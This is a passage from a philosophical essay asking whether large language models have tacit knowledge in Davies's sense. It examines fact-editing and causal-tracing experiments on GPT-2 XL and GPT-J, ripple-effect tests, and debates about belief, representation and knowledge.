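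Linear mappings, which include the single directions that Boguraev and colleagues used, gave more sensible results. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, these mappings came close to perfect only after full training, and they improved roughly in step with the model's own performance. Flexible mappings also failed when the test sentences used names that were absent from the mapping's training data. A mapping that merely labels List's states would fail in the same way, because we can't work out the states for fifteen of the "b" strings from the states for the other ten. We therefore have good reason to give more weight to experiments like that of Boguraev and colleagues, who tested their directions on constructions left out of the search and compared the results with controls.

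Sutter and colleagues advise using linear mappings if there is reason to think that the network encodes the relevant features linearly, but they admit that they can't justify this preference formally. There is at least a practical argument for it, since a unit responds to a projection of its inputs, and the next layer can immediately use a property that shows up in a projection. However, several layers together can extract a property that no single projection reveals. A linear search may therefore miss a rule's common cause if the network has one in a more complicated form, while a flexible search may find a common cause that the mapping itself supplied. Davies has the same difficulty in excluding shared properties that are too artificial to count.

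## Do large language models have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense?

Budding argues that large language models can have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, and that there is preliminary evidence that some do. She first loosens the constraint of syntactic structure, because she thinks language models can't meet it in its original form. She then argues that an experiment on editing facts inside two models found something close to causal common factors.

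Her rules are facts, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and not principles of grammar.

### Similar patterns in place of a shared property

Budding keeps Davies's constraints of semantic description and causal systematicity unchanged. Davies requires inputs with related meanings to share a property, but Budding requires only that the model give them similar patterns, which lie close together if we treat each pattern's numbers as coordinates.

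Budding thinks that the embedding layer, which converts each token into a list of numbers, leads a language model to process related inputs in similar ways. She draws on the distributional hypothesis in linguistics, which is that words found in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. "Doctor" and "nurse", for example, occur near many of the same words, so training tends to give them similar embeddings. Budding argues that this similarity leads to the similar processing that Davies wanted the shared property to produce. She admits that it is difficult to confirm that related inputs take the same route through a model, and relies on editing experiments as indirect evidence.

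Nardi Lam had already connected tacit knowledge with AI in *Explanations in AI as Claims of Tacit Knowledge* (2022). According to Budding, Lam argues that explainable AI, which tries to show how networks arrive at their outputs, should aim to identify and describe tacit knowledge, but does not show that networks have any.

Treating explanations as claims of tacit knowledge makes them more demanding. Budding mentions a vision model that labelled pictures of horses correctly, but only because all the horse pictures in its training set had a watermark. "It labels watermarked pictures as horses" and "it labels horses as horses" both fit its answers on those pictures, but as claims of tacit knowledge they conflict because they imply different causes for those answers. If the first is right, adding the watermark to a picture of a car should push the model towards "horse".

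Budding also suggests two ways to distinguish tacit from explicit knowledge. On the first, knowledge is tacit if an observer needs special tools and a lot of interpretation to find it. On the second, it is tacit only if nobody could describe the relevant structure in meaningful terms, even in principle. If researchers found and interpreted a rule for subject-verb agreement in a network, the rule would be explicit by the second standard. Davies would still call it tacit, because the network contains no formulation of the rule. Budding's argument about language models doesn't depend on the second standard.

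### Finding where a model stores a fact

Her main evidence comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues' *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They studied GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), both small and old by 2026 standards. They treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, the subject is the Space Needle, the relation is being in a city, and the object is Seattle.

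To find which internal states matter for a fact, they use a method called causal tracing, which runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model receives "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record every internal state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The model no longer has a clear signal about which building the prompt mentions, so it usually gets the answer wrong.
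3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put one state back to its value from the clean run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that state carries information that the model uses to answer.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in the 15th layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect there came from the feed-forward layers. Restoring their contributions alone recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

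Meng and colleagues infer that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve stored information about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that later attention layers copy this information to the position where the model predicts the next word.

### Changing one fact

If this is right, we should be able to change a fact the model has stored by changing the weights of one such layer. Meng and colleagues treat the layer's outgoing weights as a memory that stores pairs of keys and values. The key is the activation pattern of the layer's hidden units at the last token of "Space Needle". The value is the pattern that the layer adds to the model's running list of numbers.

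To move the Space Needle to Paris, they search for a value that makes the model predict "Paris", and then alter the weights so that the old key produces the new value. The new weights are

*W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ

where *W* is the original set of weights, *k* is the key, and *C* records which hidden units tend to be active together in ordinary text. The pattern *C*⁻¹*k* picks out what is distinctive about this key, and Λ is the size of the change needed. The formula produces the new value while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible.

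The earlier network with four weights illustrates the formula. Suppose we want "forty", whose pattern is 1, 1, 1, 1, to add 60 to the total instead of 40. If the four words occur equally often, the distinctive pattern for "forty" is ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼. Multiplying each word's pattern by this one, entry by entry, and adding the results gives 1 for "forty" and 0 for the other three words. We need a change of 20, so we add 20 × ¼ = 5 to every weight, which is the same edit that earlier changed only "forty".

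In a language model, the key varies with the text before the subject, so Meng and colleagues average it over 50 short random texts, each followed by the subject's name.

They tested their method on a set of false statements called CounterFact. To measure generalisation, they rephrased the prompt for each edit and counted how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. To measure specificity, they used prompts about similar subjects. For instance, after an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris, the model should still give "Seattle" a higher probability than "Paris" as the location of other things in Seattle.

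| | Generalisation (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL before editing | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL after the weight edit | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-2 XL after ordinary training on the new fact | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-J before editing | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J after the weight edit | 99.1 | 78.9 |
| GPT-J after ordinary training on the new fact | 96.6 | 10.3 |

The edits also affected longer passages. After an edit that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text in which he had collaborated with "a fellow physician" and was known for inventing the first vaccine. Its output still described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as working in astronomy, a mistake it had also contained before the edit.

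Budding takes this to be roughly the pattern that a causal common factor should produce. If every answer about where the Space Needle is depends on one mechanism, changing that mechanism should change all those answers and no others.

### How good are the scores?

Budding points out that the scores fall short of the 100 per cent that a fully systematic network would get on both measures. She suggests that some edits may miss the common factor, or that the factors may not be cleanly separate in a network where the same units take part in many processes.

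Her evidence on specificity is stronger than she suggests. The unedited GPT-2 XL gave the higher probability to the true answer for only 78.1 per cent of the similar subjects, so the edits lowered that figure by 2.7 points, not 25. In GPT-J they lowered it by about 4 points.

The generalisation score, however, is lenient, because it counts a success whenever the new answer is more probable than the old one, by any margin. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer led the old one by an average of 97.9 percentage points with the exact prompt used for the edit, but by 62.7 points with rephrased prompts. The edit therefore made the new answer more probable for nearly all the rephrasings, but by a much smaller average margin than for the original wording. If a single mechanism produced all these answers in the same way, it is hard to see why the wording would matter so much.

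This is less of a problem for Budding given what Davies concluded. She says that Davies denies that neural networks can acquire tacit knowledge, but his 1989 conclusion is only that typical networks don't *strictly* have it. An edit that carries over to most rephrasings with somewhat reduced force is about what we should expect from a network that has tacit knowledge approximately. Budding uses a looser standard than Davies, so the same results could be consistent with both of their conclusions.

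### Edits that work in the wrong place

Budding's other main caution comes from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), who tested in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether an edit works best in the layer where tracing locates the fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J already stated correctly and edited each one separately at nine layers. Tracing placed many of the facts outside the fourth to ninth layers, the range that researchers usually edit.

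Whether tracing had located a fact in the edited layer made almost no difference to how well the edit worked. On average, edits in the sixth layer achieved 99 per cent of the greatest possible increase in the new answer's probability, and edits at every other layer tested, except the last, achieved more than 96 per cent. In the sixth layer, edits worked slightly worse on facts that tracing placed there more strongly. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

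Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with rephrased prompts, another model and other ways of editing, with similar results. They also tried several other versions of the task, such as erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing never explained more than about an additional 3 per cent of the variation.

Their suggested explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." A transformer builds up information gradually over its layers, so an edit in one layer may override what the others contribute. In their view, tracing still shows where a model carries information about a fact, which is a different question from where to intervene to change the answer.

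Budding infers that tracing may not reliably locate common factors, and that a factor may span several layers. A more serious difficulty, which she does not discuss, is that an edit puts a new cause into the model, so its effects may reveal nothing about the causes that were there before.

List, the reader with 125 separate pieces of knowledge, shows the problem. Suppose someone fits her with a device that detects an initial "b" and replaces the sound she is about to make with a "d". Her pronunciation changes for all 25 strings that begin with "b" and for none of the other 100, so the device would get perfect scores for generalisation and specificity. But she still has a separate piece of knowledge for each string, and the common cause is the device, which wasn't there before.

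Similarly, GPT-J may have had several partly separate routes to the answer "Seattle", and the edit may have overridden them all. This is a realistic possibility because edits have been found to succeed where tracing doesn't locate the fact. Tracing is less open to the objection, since it restores states that the model itself computed. But it restores each state to the prompt it came from, so it doesn't show that different wordings share a cause. A better test would take the state from one wording and insert it into another.

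In her doctoral dissertation, *What do language models know when they know language?*, completed in November 2025, Budding uses the philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation to set criteria for identifying common factors. She evaluates two methods that rely on interventions and concludes that there is convincing but preliminary evidence that at least one of them identifies tacit knowledge in current language models.

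### Did Davies's condition need loosening?

The device fitted to List could work only because the 25 strings share something it can detect. A successful edit is therefore fairly good evidence that the inputs share a usable property, although it is poor evidence of an existing common cause. So Budding may have given up more of Davies's condition than she had to.

For single tokens, the strict condition seems to hold at the input. Meng and colleagues describe the first state at each position as the token's constant embedding plus a pattern for the position, so the token always contributes the same numbers. Those numbers are physical, correspond to a particular word, and affect everything the model does next. They match meaning imperfectly, since "bank" has one embedding whether it refers to money or to a river, but this is because the word is ambiguous, not because the representation is distributed.

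Budding says that embeddings contain information about context and that transformers lack identical representations at the input. This is true of whole sentences and of the states in later layers, but not of a single token's initial embedding.

The strict condition is harder to meet when the model has to combine tokens. GPT-J divides "Space Needle" into "Space", "Need" and "le", and none of their embeddings represents the building. The model has to use attention to construct a pattern for the building at the last token, and that pattern varies with the surrounding text.

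Even then, the patterns may share something close to a constant property. The altered layer multiplies the incoming pattern by *C*⁻¹*k*, which gives a projection of the key, and adds the new information in proportion to that projection. Suppose that "forty" in the four-weight network sometimes has the pattern 1, 1, 1, 0.8. Its projection is then 0.95 instead of 1, and the edit adds 19 instead of 20. The edits in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J worked on many rephrased prompts, which would have been unlikely if the corresponding projection had varied wildly. This is better evidence for Davies's condition than closeness is, although it doesn't show that the unedited model used that projection.

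Paraphrases are a harder test than the generalisation score suggests because, as Hase and colleagues explain, the rephrased prompts in CounterFact always keep the exact wording of the subject. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" share the subject's tokens, but a prompt about "the iron tower built for the Paris exhibition of 1889" does not contain them. If that prompt engages the same mechanism, the model must have constructed the shared property itself. Neither constant embeddings nor these scores show that the model does this.

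### Closeness and common causes

Budding could reply that similarity between patterns is enough in such cases, since a good model has similar patterns for the name and the description somewhere in its layers. But similar patterns can produce the same answer through different mixtures of causes, as the two patterns for "F" did in the earlier example.

Two patterns can also be close when a mechanism has to tell them apart. The Eiffel Tower and the Brandenburg Gate occur in similar contexts because both are famous monuments in European capitals, so the distributional hypothesis predicts that their patterns will be similar too. A mechanism for the Eiffel Tower's location has to respond to the first pattern and not the second, so it needs a boundary between them, which a measure of distance doesn't supply.

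Suppose the model does draw such a boundary, and later layers treat every pattern inside it the same way. Falling inside the boundary is then a shared property that engages the mechanism, like the range of voltages in the earlier reading machine, so Davies's original condition holds and doesn't need to be weakened. If the later layers instead treat each pattern a little differently, nearby patterns will usually lead to similar answers, but they won't have an exact common cause. Budding wants closeness to secure a common cause where no property is shared, and it does so in neither case.

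### A list of facts or a modular theory?

Even if one mechanism produces the answer however we ask where the Eiffel Tower is, the model may know only a list of facts. Davies, however, developed his account for theories whose rules combine, so that several shared causes contribute to each result.

Suppose a model can name the city, country, currency and language for twenty landmarks, five each in Paris, London, Tokyo and Cairo. A listiform theory needs 80 axioms, one for each answer. An articulated theory needs 33. Twenty give each landmark's city, twelve give each city's country, currency and language, and one says that a landmark has the country, currency and language of its city.

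Now suppose we edit two models so that they place the Eiffel Tower in London instead of Paris. In a model with tacit knowledge of the articulated theory, the edit changes all four answers about the tower. In a model with tacit knowledge of the list, it changes only the answer about the city, so the model places the tower in London but still answers that visitors pay in euros. Both models give the new answer to rephrased questions about the city, so generalisation across wordings, which is Budding's main evidence, can't distinguish the two theories. To distinguish them, we need to test whether the edit also changes the answers that depend on the tower's location.

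Meng and colleagues report one result that favours the list. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

Researchers call the consequences of an edit ripple effects. An edit should change some related facts and leave others alone. In an example from *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026), an edit that changes who is president of the United States should also change who is first lady, but not the capital or the currency. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) explains the usual tests with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling. *SUIT* (2025) reports how three editing methods scored on these tests after 100 edits to facts about well-known subjects. One of them, MEMIT, is a successor to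 Meng and colleagues' method and spreads each edit over several layers. The other two are more recent.

| What the test checks | Example | AlphaEdit (%) | SUIT (%) | MEMIT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another name for the subject | The sibling of Prince, under his full name | 100 | 100 | 13 |
| A further fact about the new answer | The profession of Prince's sibling | 48 | 50 | 26 |
| A description of the subject | The sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 0 | 0 | 0 |
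| Facts that follow logically | The new first lady, after a change of president | 21 | 26 | 19 |
| Other facts about the subject, which should not change | Prince's mother | 60 | 50 | 22 |

The two more recent methods worked perfectly when the question used another name for the subject, but all three methods scored zero when the question only described him. The zeros may be partly due to the test itself. CounterFact leaves out this hard kind of paraphrase. Facts that follow logically from an edit changed only about a fifth to a quarter of the time.

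*ChainEdit* (2025) gives an example of such a failure. After an edit changes Alice's father to Carol, the model still outputs Rose as her mother. It should now output Carol's wife, under the approximate rule that a person's mother is their father's spouse. The paper proposes applying this rule outside the model's weights. A program matches the edit to the rule, queries the model for Carol's spouse, gets "Mary", and adds "Alice's mother is Mary" as a second edit. The second edit is needed because the stored fact about Alice's mother doesn't depend on the stored fact about her father.

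If a successful edit is only weak evidence for a common cause, a failed edit is only weak evidence that the model lacks one and knows a list instead. "The founder of Paisley Park Records" doesn't contain Prince's name, so it may never produce the key that the new information depends on. The unedited model could still use a single state for Prince's sibling in both questions, somewhere the edit doesn't reach. Edited models also score about 50 per cent on further facts, such as the sibling's profession, so they can sometimes combine a new fact with an old one.

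Meng and colleagues' account of how a model recalls facts suggests how it could have a modular theory. In their account, the key used to retrieve information depends on the subject and not on the question. The model would therefore retrieve the same information about the Eiffel Tower whether asked for its city or its height, and later layers would select the relevant part. The model's answers to all questions about the Eiffel Tower would share one cause, and its answers to all questions about location would share another, much as Evans's speaker has one state for each name and one for each predicate. This could also explain why editing one fact about Prince disturbs others, since the edit changes what the model retrieves whenever his name appears.

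The tracing results support the first half of this picture, because they show that the state at the end of the subject's name matters a great deal. They don't show that a single mechanism selects locations for every subject. To test that, researchers could use questions about some landmarks to alter the selecting mechanism, then check whether the same change affects answers about where other landmarks are.

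## Is tacit knowledge a kind of knowledge?

If further experiments showed that a language model has one mechanism for each landmark and another that selects locations for all of them, the model would tacitly know a modular theory in Davies's sense. This would not settle whether it knows anything in the ordinary sense, a question Budding sets aside.

People can only know what is true, so nobody can know that the Space Needle is in Paris. But a false theory can meet Davies's requirement for tacit knowledge, because the requirement compares a theory's structure with the causes in a system, and false theories have structure too. If an edit to the model worked perfectly, a single mechanism would produce all its answers placing the Space Needle in Paris, and the model would meet the requirement for a falsehood. Likewise, a child who has learned that "forty" stands for 50 could have a single state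 for "forty" that makes them get every numeral from "forty" to "forty-nine" wrong.

Ordinary knowledge is usually thought to involve belief as well as truth. We could simply add the requirement that a tacitly known theory be true, but there are several reasons to doubt that tacit states are beliefs.

### A rule that a child can't state

A six-year-old hears "Mary's sister blamed herself" and understands that the sister blamed the sister, not Mary. Linguists explain this with the rule that, roughly, "herself" must refer back to a phrase that combines directly with a larger phrase containing "herself". "Mary's sister" qualifies because it combines with "blamed herself". "Mary" doesn't, because it combines only with the rest of "Mary's sister", which doesn't contain "herself". If a single state helps produce the child's understanding of all such sentences, she tacitly knows the rule, even though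 she doesn't know what a phrase is.

In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), Stich calls states like hers subdoxastic, meaning that they lie below the level of belief. They help to cause beliefs, such as her belief about whom the sister blamed, but they lack two features that beliefs have.

One is access to consciousness. If the child believes that it is raining, she can normally notice that she believes it and tell someone. She can't do this with the rule, however hard she thinks about it.

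The other is inferential integration, which means that beliefs combine to produce new beliefs. Suppose the child's mother is a linguist who believes that if this rule holds in English, Chomsky is mistaken about something. She has tacitly known the rule since childhood, but she won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken until she also comes to believe the rule, perhaps by studying examples. She could even deny the rule in print while still following it when she speaks.

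A state can be consciously accessible without being inferentially integrated with a person's beliefs, and vice versa. The blog post *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* describes someone who is disposed to judge that a principle of syntax is true, and who believes that if it is true then Chomsky is mistaken, but who is not disposed to draw the conclusion. It seems fair to criticise her for failing to think the matter through, as we would with any belief. In the reverse case, a person's tacit state leads her to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, but she has no idea why she thinks so, and the conclusion seems to her like a hunch. These reactions suggest that conscious access matters more than integration in deciding which states we hold to standards of rationality.

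If so, experiments on networks can't show that a state is a belief unless they also show something about consciousness, and the interventions described so far are not designed to do that. Integration is easier to test. Many language models can interpret "herself" correctly and state the rule in a linguist's terms. Researchers could alter the mechanism behind a model's interpretations, so that it takes "herself" to mean Mary, and then ask it to state the rule. If the model still gave the same rule, the mechanism would be as isolated as the mother's tacit state.

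### One project or many

Evans distinguished tacit knowledge from belief by what each is used for. A man who believes a substance is poisonous may avoid it, keep it away from his children, or slip it into an enemy's drink, depending on his desires and other beliefs. A rat that has learned to avoid the same substance only avoids it. Evans thought a speaker's tacit knowledge is more like the rat's state than the man's, because the speaker uses it only to speak and understand a language.

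The child's rule for "herself" fits this description well, but the facts that Budding discusses fit it less well, because a model can use the location of the Eiffel Tower to give directions, plan a holiday or write a story. A critic could reply that the model has only one project, predicting the next token. But everything people do with their beliefs involves moving their muscles, and we don't conclude that they have only one project.

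A more useful question is whether the effects of a state depend on the system's other states, as the effects of the man's belief do. Tests of ripple effects are relevant here. If a model places the Eiffel Tower in London after an edit but still answers that visitors pay in euros, the new information about the tower's location isn't available for questions about money. By Evans's standard, that makes the information less like a belief, even if it controls every answer about which city the tower is in.

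### Content without concepts

Davies adds that beliefs and tacit states differ in their content. To believe that "herself" must refer back to a certain kind of phrase, a person needs the concept of a phrase. The child's tacit state does not require this concept. Philosophers call a state's content nonconceptual if someone can be in that state without having the concepts we would use to describe that content.

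Davies holds that the content of tacit knowledge is at least partly nonconceptual. The qualification "at least partly" makes sense for the rule that "forty" stands for 40, because a child who knows this rule tacitly may well have the concept of the number 40 but could lack the concept of a word's standing for something.

This would help explain why tacit states are isolated. If reasoning works on concepts, a state that doesn't involve the child's concepts can't supply her with a premise. The mother is a harder case because she has the concepts needed to state the rule. Davies can say that her tacit state still doesn't involve them, and that she gained an additional belief by studying syntax. She would then have two states concerning one rule, and could lose either without losing the other.

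It's less clear how to apply this distinction to networks, since people disagree about whether networks have concepts. One of Evans's conditions may help. He held that a person who can think that John is bald and that Harry is happy must also be able to think that John is happy. A model with one state for each landmark and one for each kind of question would have a similar ability, because it could combine any landmark with any kind of question. Passing Davies's test for such a theory would therefore be some evidence of conceptual abilities. Passing it for the rule about "herself" would not, since even people can follow that rule without having the concept of a phrase.

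### Knowledge without reasons

On a traditional account, knowledge is true belief that the believer can justify. Philosophers have agreed since the 1960s that this isn't sufficient, but many still think knowledge requires belief and some kind of justification. The child seems to have neither. If someone asks her why "herself" can't mean Mary, she can say only that it doesn't sound right.

Two well-known views in epistemology do not require a person to be able to state her reasons for a belief. Reliabilists such as Alvin Goldman hold that what matters is whether the belief comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On this view, you can know that there is a cup in front of you without knowing how vision works. Tyler Burge reaches a similar result with the notion of entitlement. A person may be entitled to rely on her senses, or on her understanding of what others have told her,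 even if she can't explain what entitles her to do so.

Both replies work well for the child's belief about whom the sister blamed. She formed it by a reliable process, and she is entitled to trust her understanding of English. But it doesn't follow that she knows the *rule*. Her tacit state helps make the process reliable, just as the lens of her eye helps make her vision reliable, and nobody thinks that the lens has knowledge or is something she knows.

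To count the tacit state itself as knowledge, we would have to drop the belief requirement and apply the reliability requirement to how the speaker acquired the state. Children who grow up hearing English reliably acquire a state that fits the way English speakers use "herself", so it is no accident that the speaker's state does. This is a reasonable way to extend the concept, though someone who holds that all knowledge is belief will think we are no longer talking about knowledge.

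Suppose a researcher edits a model at random and happens to correct a mistake about where a landmark is. The model might then have exactly one mechanism behind its answers, and the answers would be true, but only by luck. A reliabilist would deny that the model knows where the landmark is. Evans and Davies consider only what currently causes a system's answers, because they want to know which theory it has. Whether the system knows that theory to be true may also depend on its past.

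### Is a language something to know about?

Chomsky eventually rejected the assumption that the language faculty, the part of the mind responsible for language, holds information about something. On his later view, as Davies reports it, saying that a child knows English means that her language faculty is in a certain state, not that she is right about some independent thing called English.

This removes the problem of justification, because her rule isn't a claim that she could justify or fail to justify. If her faculty had a different rule for "herself", she would speak a slightly different language. She might misunderstand her neighbours, but she wouldn't have a false theory of her own language.

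Much of Davies's account could survive this change, since we could still ask whether one state underlies all her interpretations of "herself". His constraint of semantic description would be harder to keep, because it requires a system's inputs and outputs to represent something. Theories of meaning also fit awkwardly, because the axiom that "a" denotes John relates a word to a man, who isn't part of anyone's language faculty.

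Chomsky's position does not help with facts about landmarks, because the Eiffel Tower is in Paris regardless of a model's state. A model that places it in London is wrong. Anyone who says that a model knows the tower's location still has to answer the questions about truth, belief and justification.

### Does a tacit state represent anything?

William Ramsey was one of the three philosophers who trained the network on sixteen propositions about dogs, cats and fish. He later argued in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that tacit states do not represent anything, and that researchers who say they do confuse representing with having dispositions.

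His argument starts from what he calls the job description challenge. Anyone who claims that part of a system is a representation must explain how it functions as one. In the opening chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, he illustrates this with a compass. The needle carries information about north because its position depends on the earth's magnetism. But it serves as a representation because people use it to find their way, and someone could understand the magnetism completely without knowing that. Nobody inside a brain or a network uses its parts as people use a compass, so a theory has to explain how anything there could have a comparable function.

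*Demands on a representational theory* also describes an imagined explanation of some mental ability that is purely mechanical and involves no representations. Such an explanation would presumably include internal states that respond to particular inputs, and an architecture that produces the right behaviour. By standards that Ramsey considers widespread, the states would count as representing those inputs, and the architecture as representing the system's know-how. Every mechanical explanation would then be representational, so we would learn almost nothing from the claim that the mind uses representations.

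Ramsey illustrates his distinction with two imaginary cars on a winding track. In the first, a rod that is pushed inwards turns the steering wheel the other way. In the second, a rudder moves along a groove, and the front wheels turn to match the rudder. For Ramsey, the rod merely passes on a cause, whereas the groove can serve as a model of the track. He thinks classical computational theories use representations like the groove and that connectionist theories mostly don't.

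A third car, which is not his, illustrates the tacit case. It runs on a circular track, and its front wheels are fixed at a slight angle to the left. The angle makes the car go round in circles, so it follows the track perfectly. Saying that the angle "encodes" information about the curve explains nothing further. Ramsey's *Tacit representation and its problems* concerns theories that link a system's dispositions to information in this way. In these theories, the whole architecture typically stores the information, with no separate structure for each thing represented.

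The systems Davies has in mind lack that last feature, since he requires a separate cause for each rule. Ramsey could still say that separate causes needn't represent anything. For example, we can predict how the fifteen-component reading machine would behave if its component for an initial "b" were removed, without supposing that this component contains information about how "b" sounds.

This seems right, and Davies could accept most of it. He requires only the inputs and outputs to have meanings, so a mechanism can embody a rule without representing it. But then tacit knowledge looks like a certain kind of causal structure that is knowledge only in name. This also leaves open what Peacocke's level 1.5 adds, since describing the information a system draws on should explain something that describing its mechanisms does not.

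A network with tacit knowledge of the articulated theory of landmarks has a better claim to meet Ramsey's challenge. Its state for Paris would be connected to its states for the Eiffel Tower and France much as the city is related to the tower and the country. The network would use those connections to work out which currency a visitor needs, so its states are closer to the groove than to the rod. Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez (2009) reply to Ramsey in *Where is Cognitive Science Heading?* that connectionist accounts can also be representational. Tonneau (2011), however, argues in *Metaphor and Truth* that Ramsey's analysis gives grounds to question every notion of inner representation, including the one Ramsey keeps.

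Ramsey admits that deciding whether something functions as a representation takes some judgement. He also does not infer that connectionist theories are false. He thinks that if they are true, we may be wrong to assume that people have beliefs.

### Knowledge as an ability

Some recent proposals credit machines with knowledge without first asking whether they have beliefs or separate rules. Yildirim and Paul (2024), in *From task structures to world models*, hold that large language models have "instrumental knowledge", which they gain by using next-word generation as an instrument. To have this knowledge is to have certain abilities. Yildirim and Paul contrast it with the "worldly knowledge" that people have, and explore how far instrumental knowledge can incorporate the structured world models that cognitive scientists attribute to people.

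Instrumental knowledge doesn't seem to require the structure that Davies asks for. Llama 3 answers subtraction problems with a large collection of overlapping heuristics, and if an ability to give the right answers is enough, it knows how to subtract. List, with her 125 separate pieces of knowledge, can read aloud just as Syst can. Proposals of this kind therefore can't serve the purpose of Davies's account, which was to help us choose between two theories that give the same results.

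Worldly knowledge comes closer to meeting Davies's requirement. On a mental map of a town, each street occurs once but belongs to many possible routes. When someone who uses such a map hears that a bridge has closed, she can change all the routes that cross it, whereas someone who has memorised each route separately has to correct them one by one. A model of the world that works like the map has causal common factors, because a single state representing the bridge affects every plan that involves it.

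Yildirim and Paul allow worldly knowledge to come in degrees. They suggest that a language model with limited resources makes an implicit trade-off between modelling the world and meeting the demands of its task, and that how much worldly knowledge it recovers depends on this trade-off. Such a network might have a single mechanism where that saves resources and several heuristics where they are good enough. This would fit the mixed results from arithmetic and grammar, though the experiments didn't test for a trade-off.

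A system can meet Davies's requirement and have hardly any knowledge of the world. Syst's fifteen rules relate letters to sounds, so Syst could follow them without understanding any of the words.

Goddu, Noë and Thompson reject the whole approach in *LLMs don't know anything*, partly because they think Yildirim and Paul treat language models as agents when they are only models. Forecasters can learn from a computer model of the weather that it will probably rain tomorrow, but nobody credits the program with knowing this. If Goddu and colleagues are right, finding one mechanism for each rule inside a language model wouldn't show that the model knows anything, because it still wouldn't be an agent. Davies's requirement can't answer this objection, since a reading machine with fifteen components meets the requirement but isn't an agent either.
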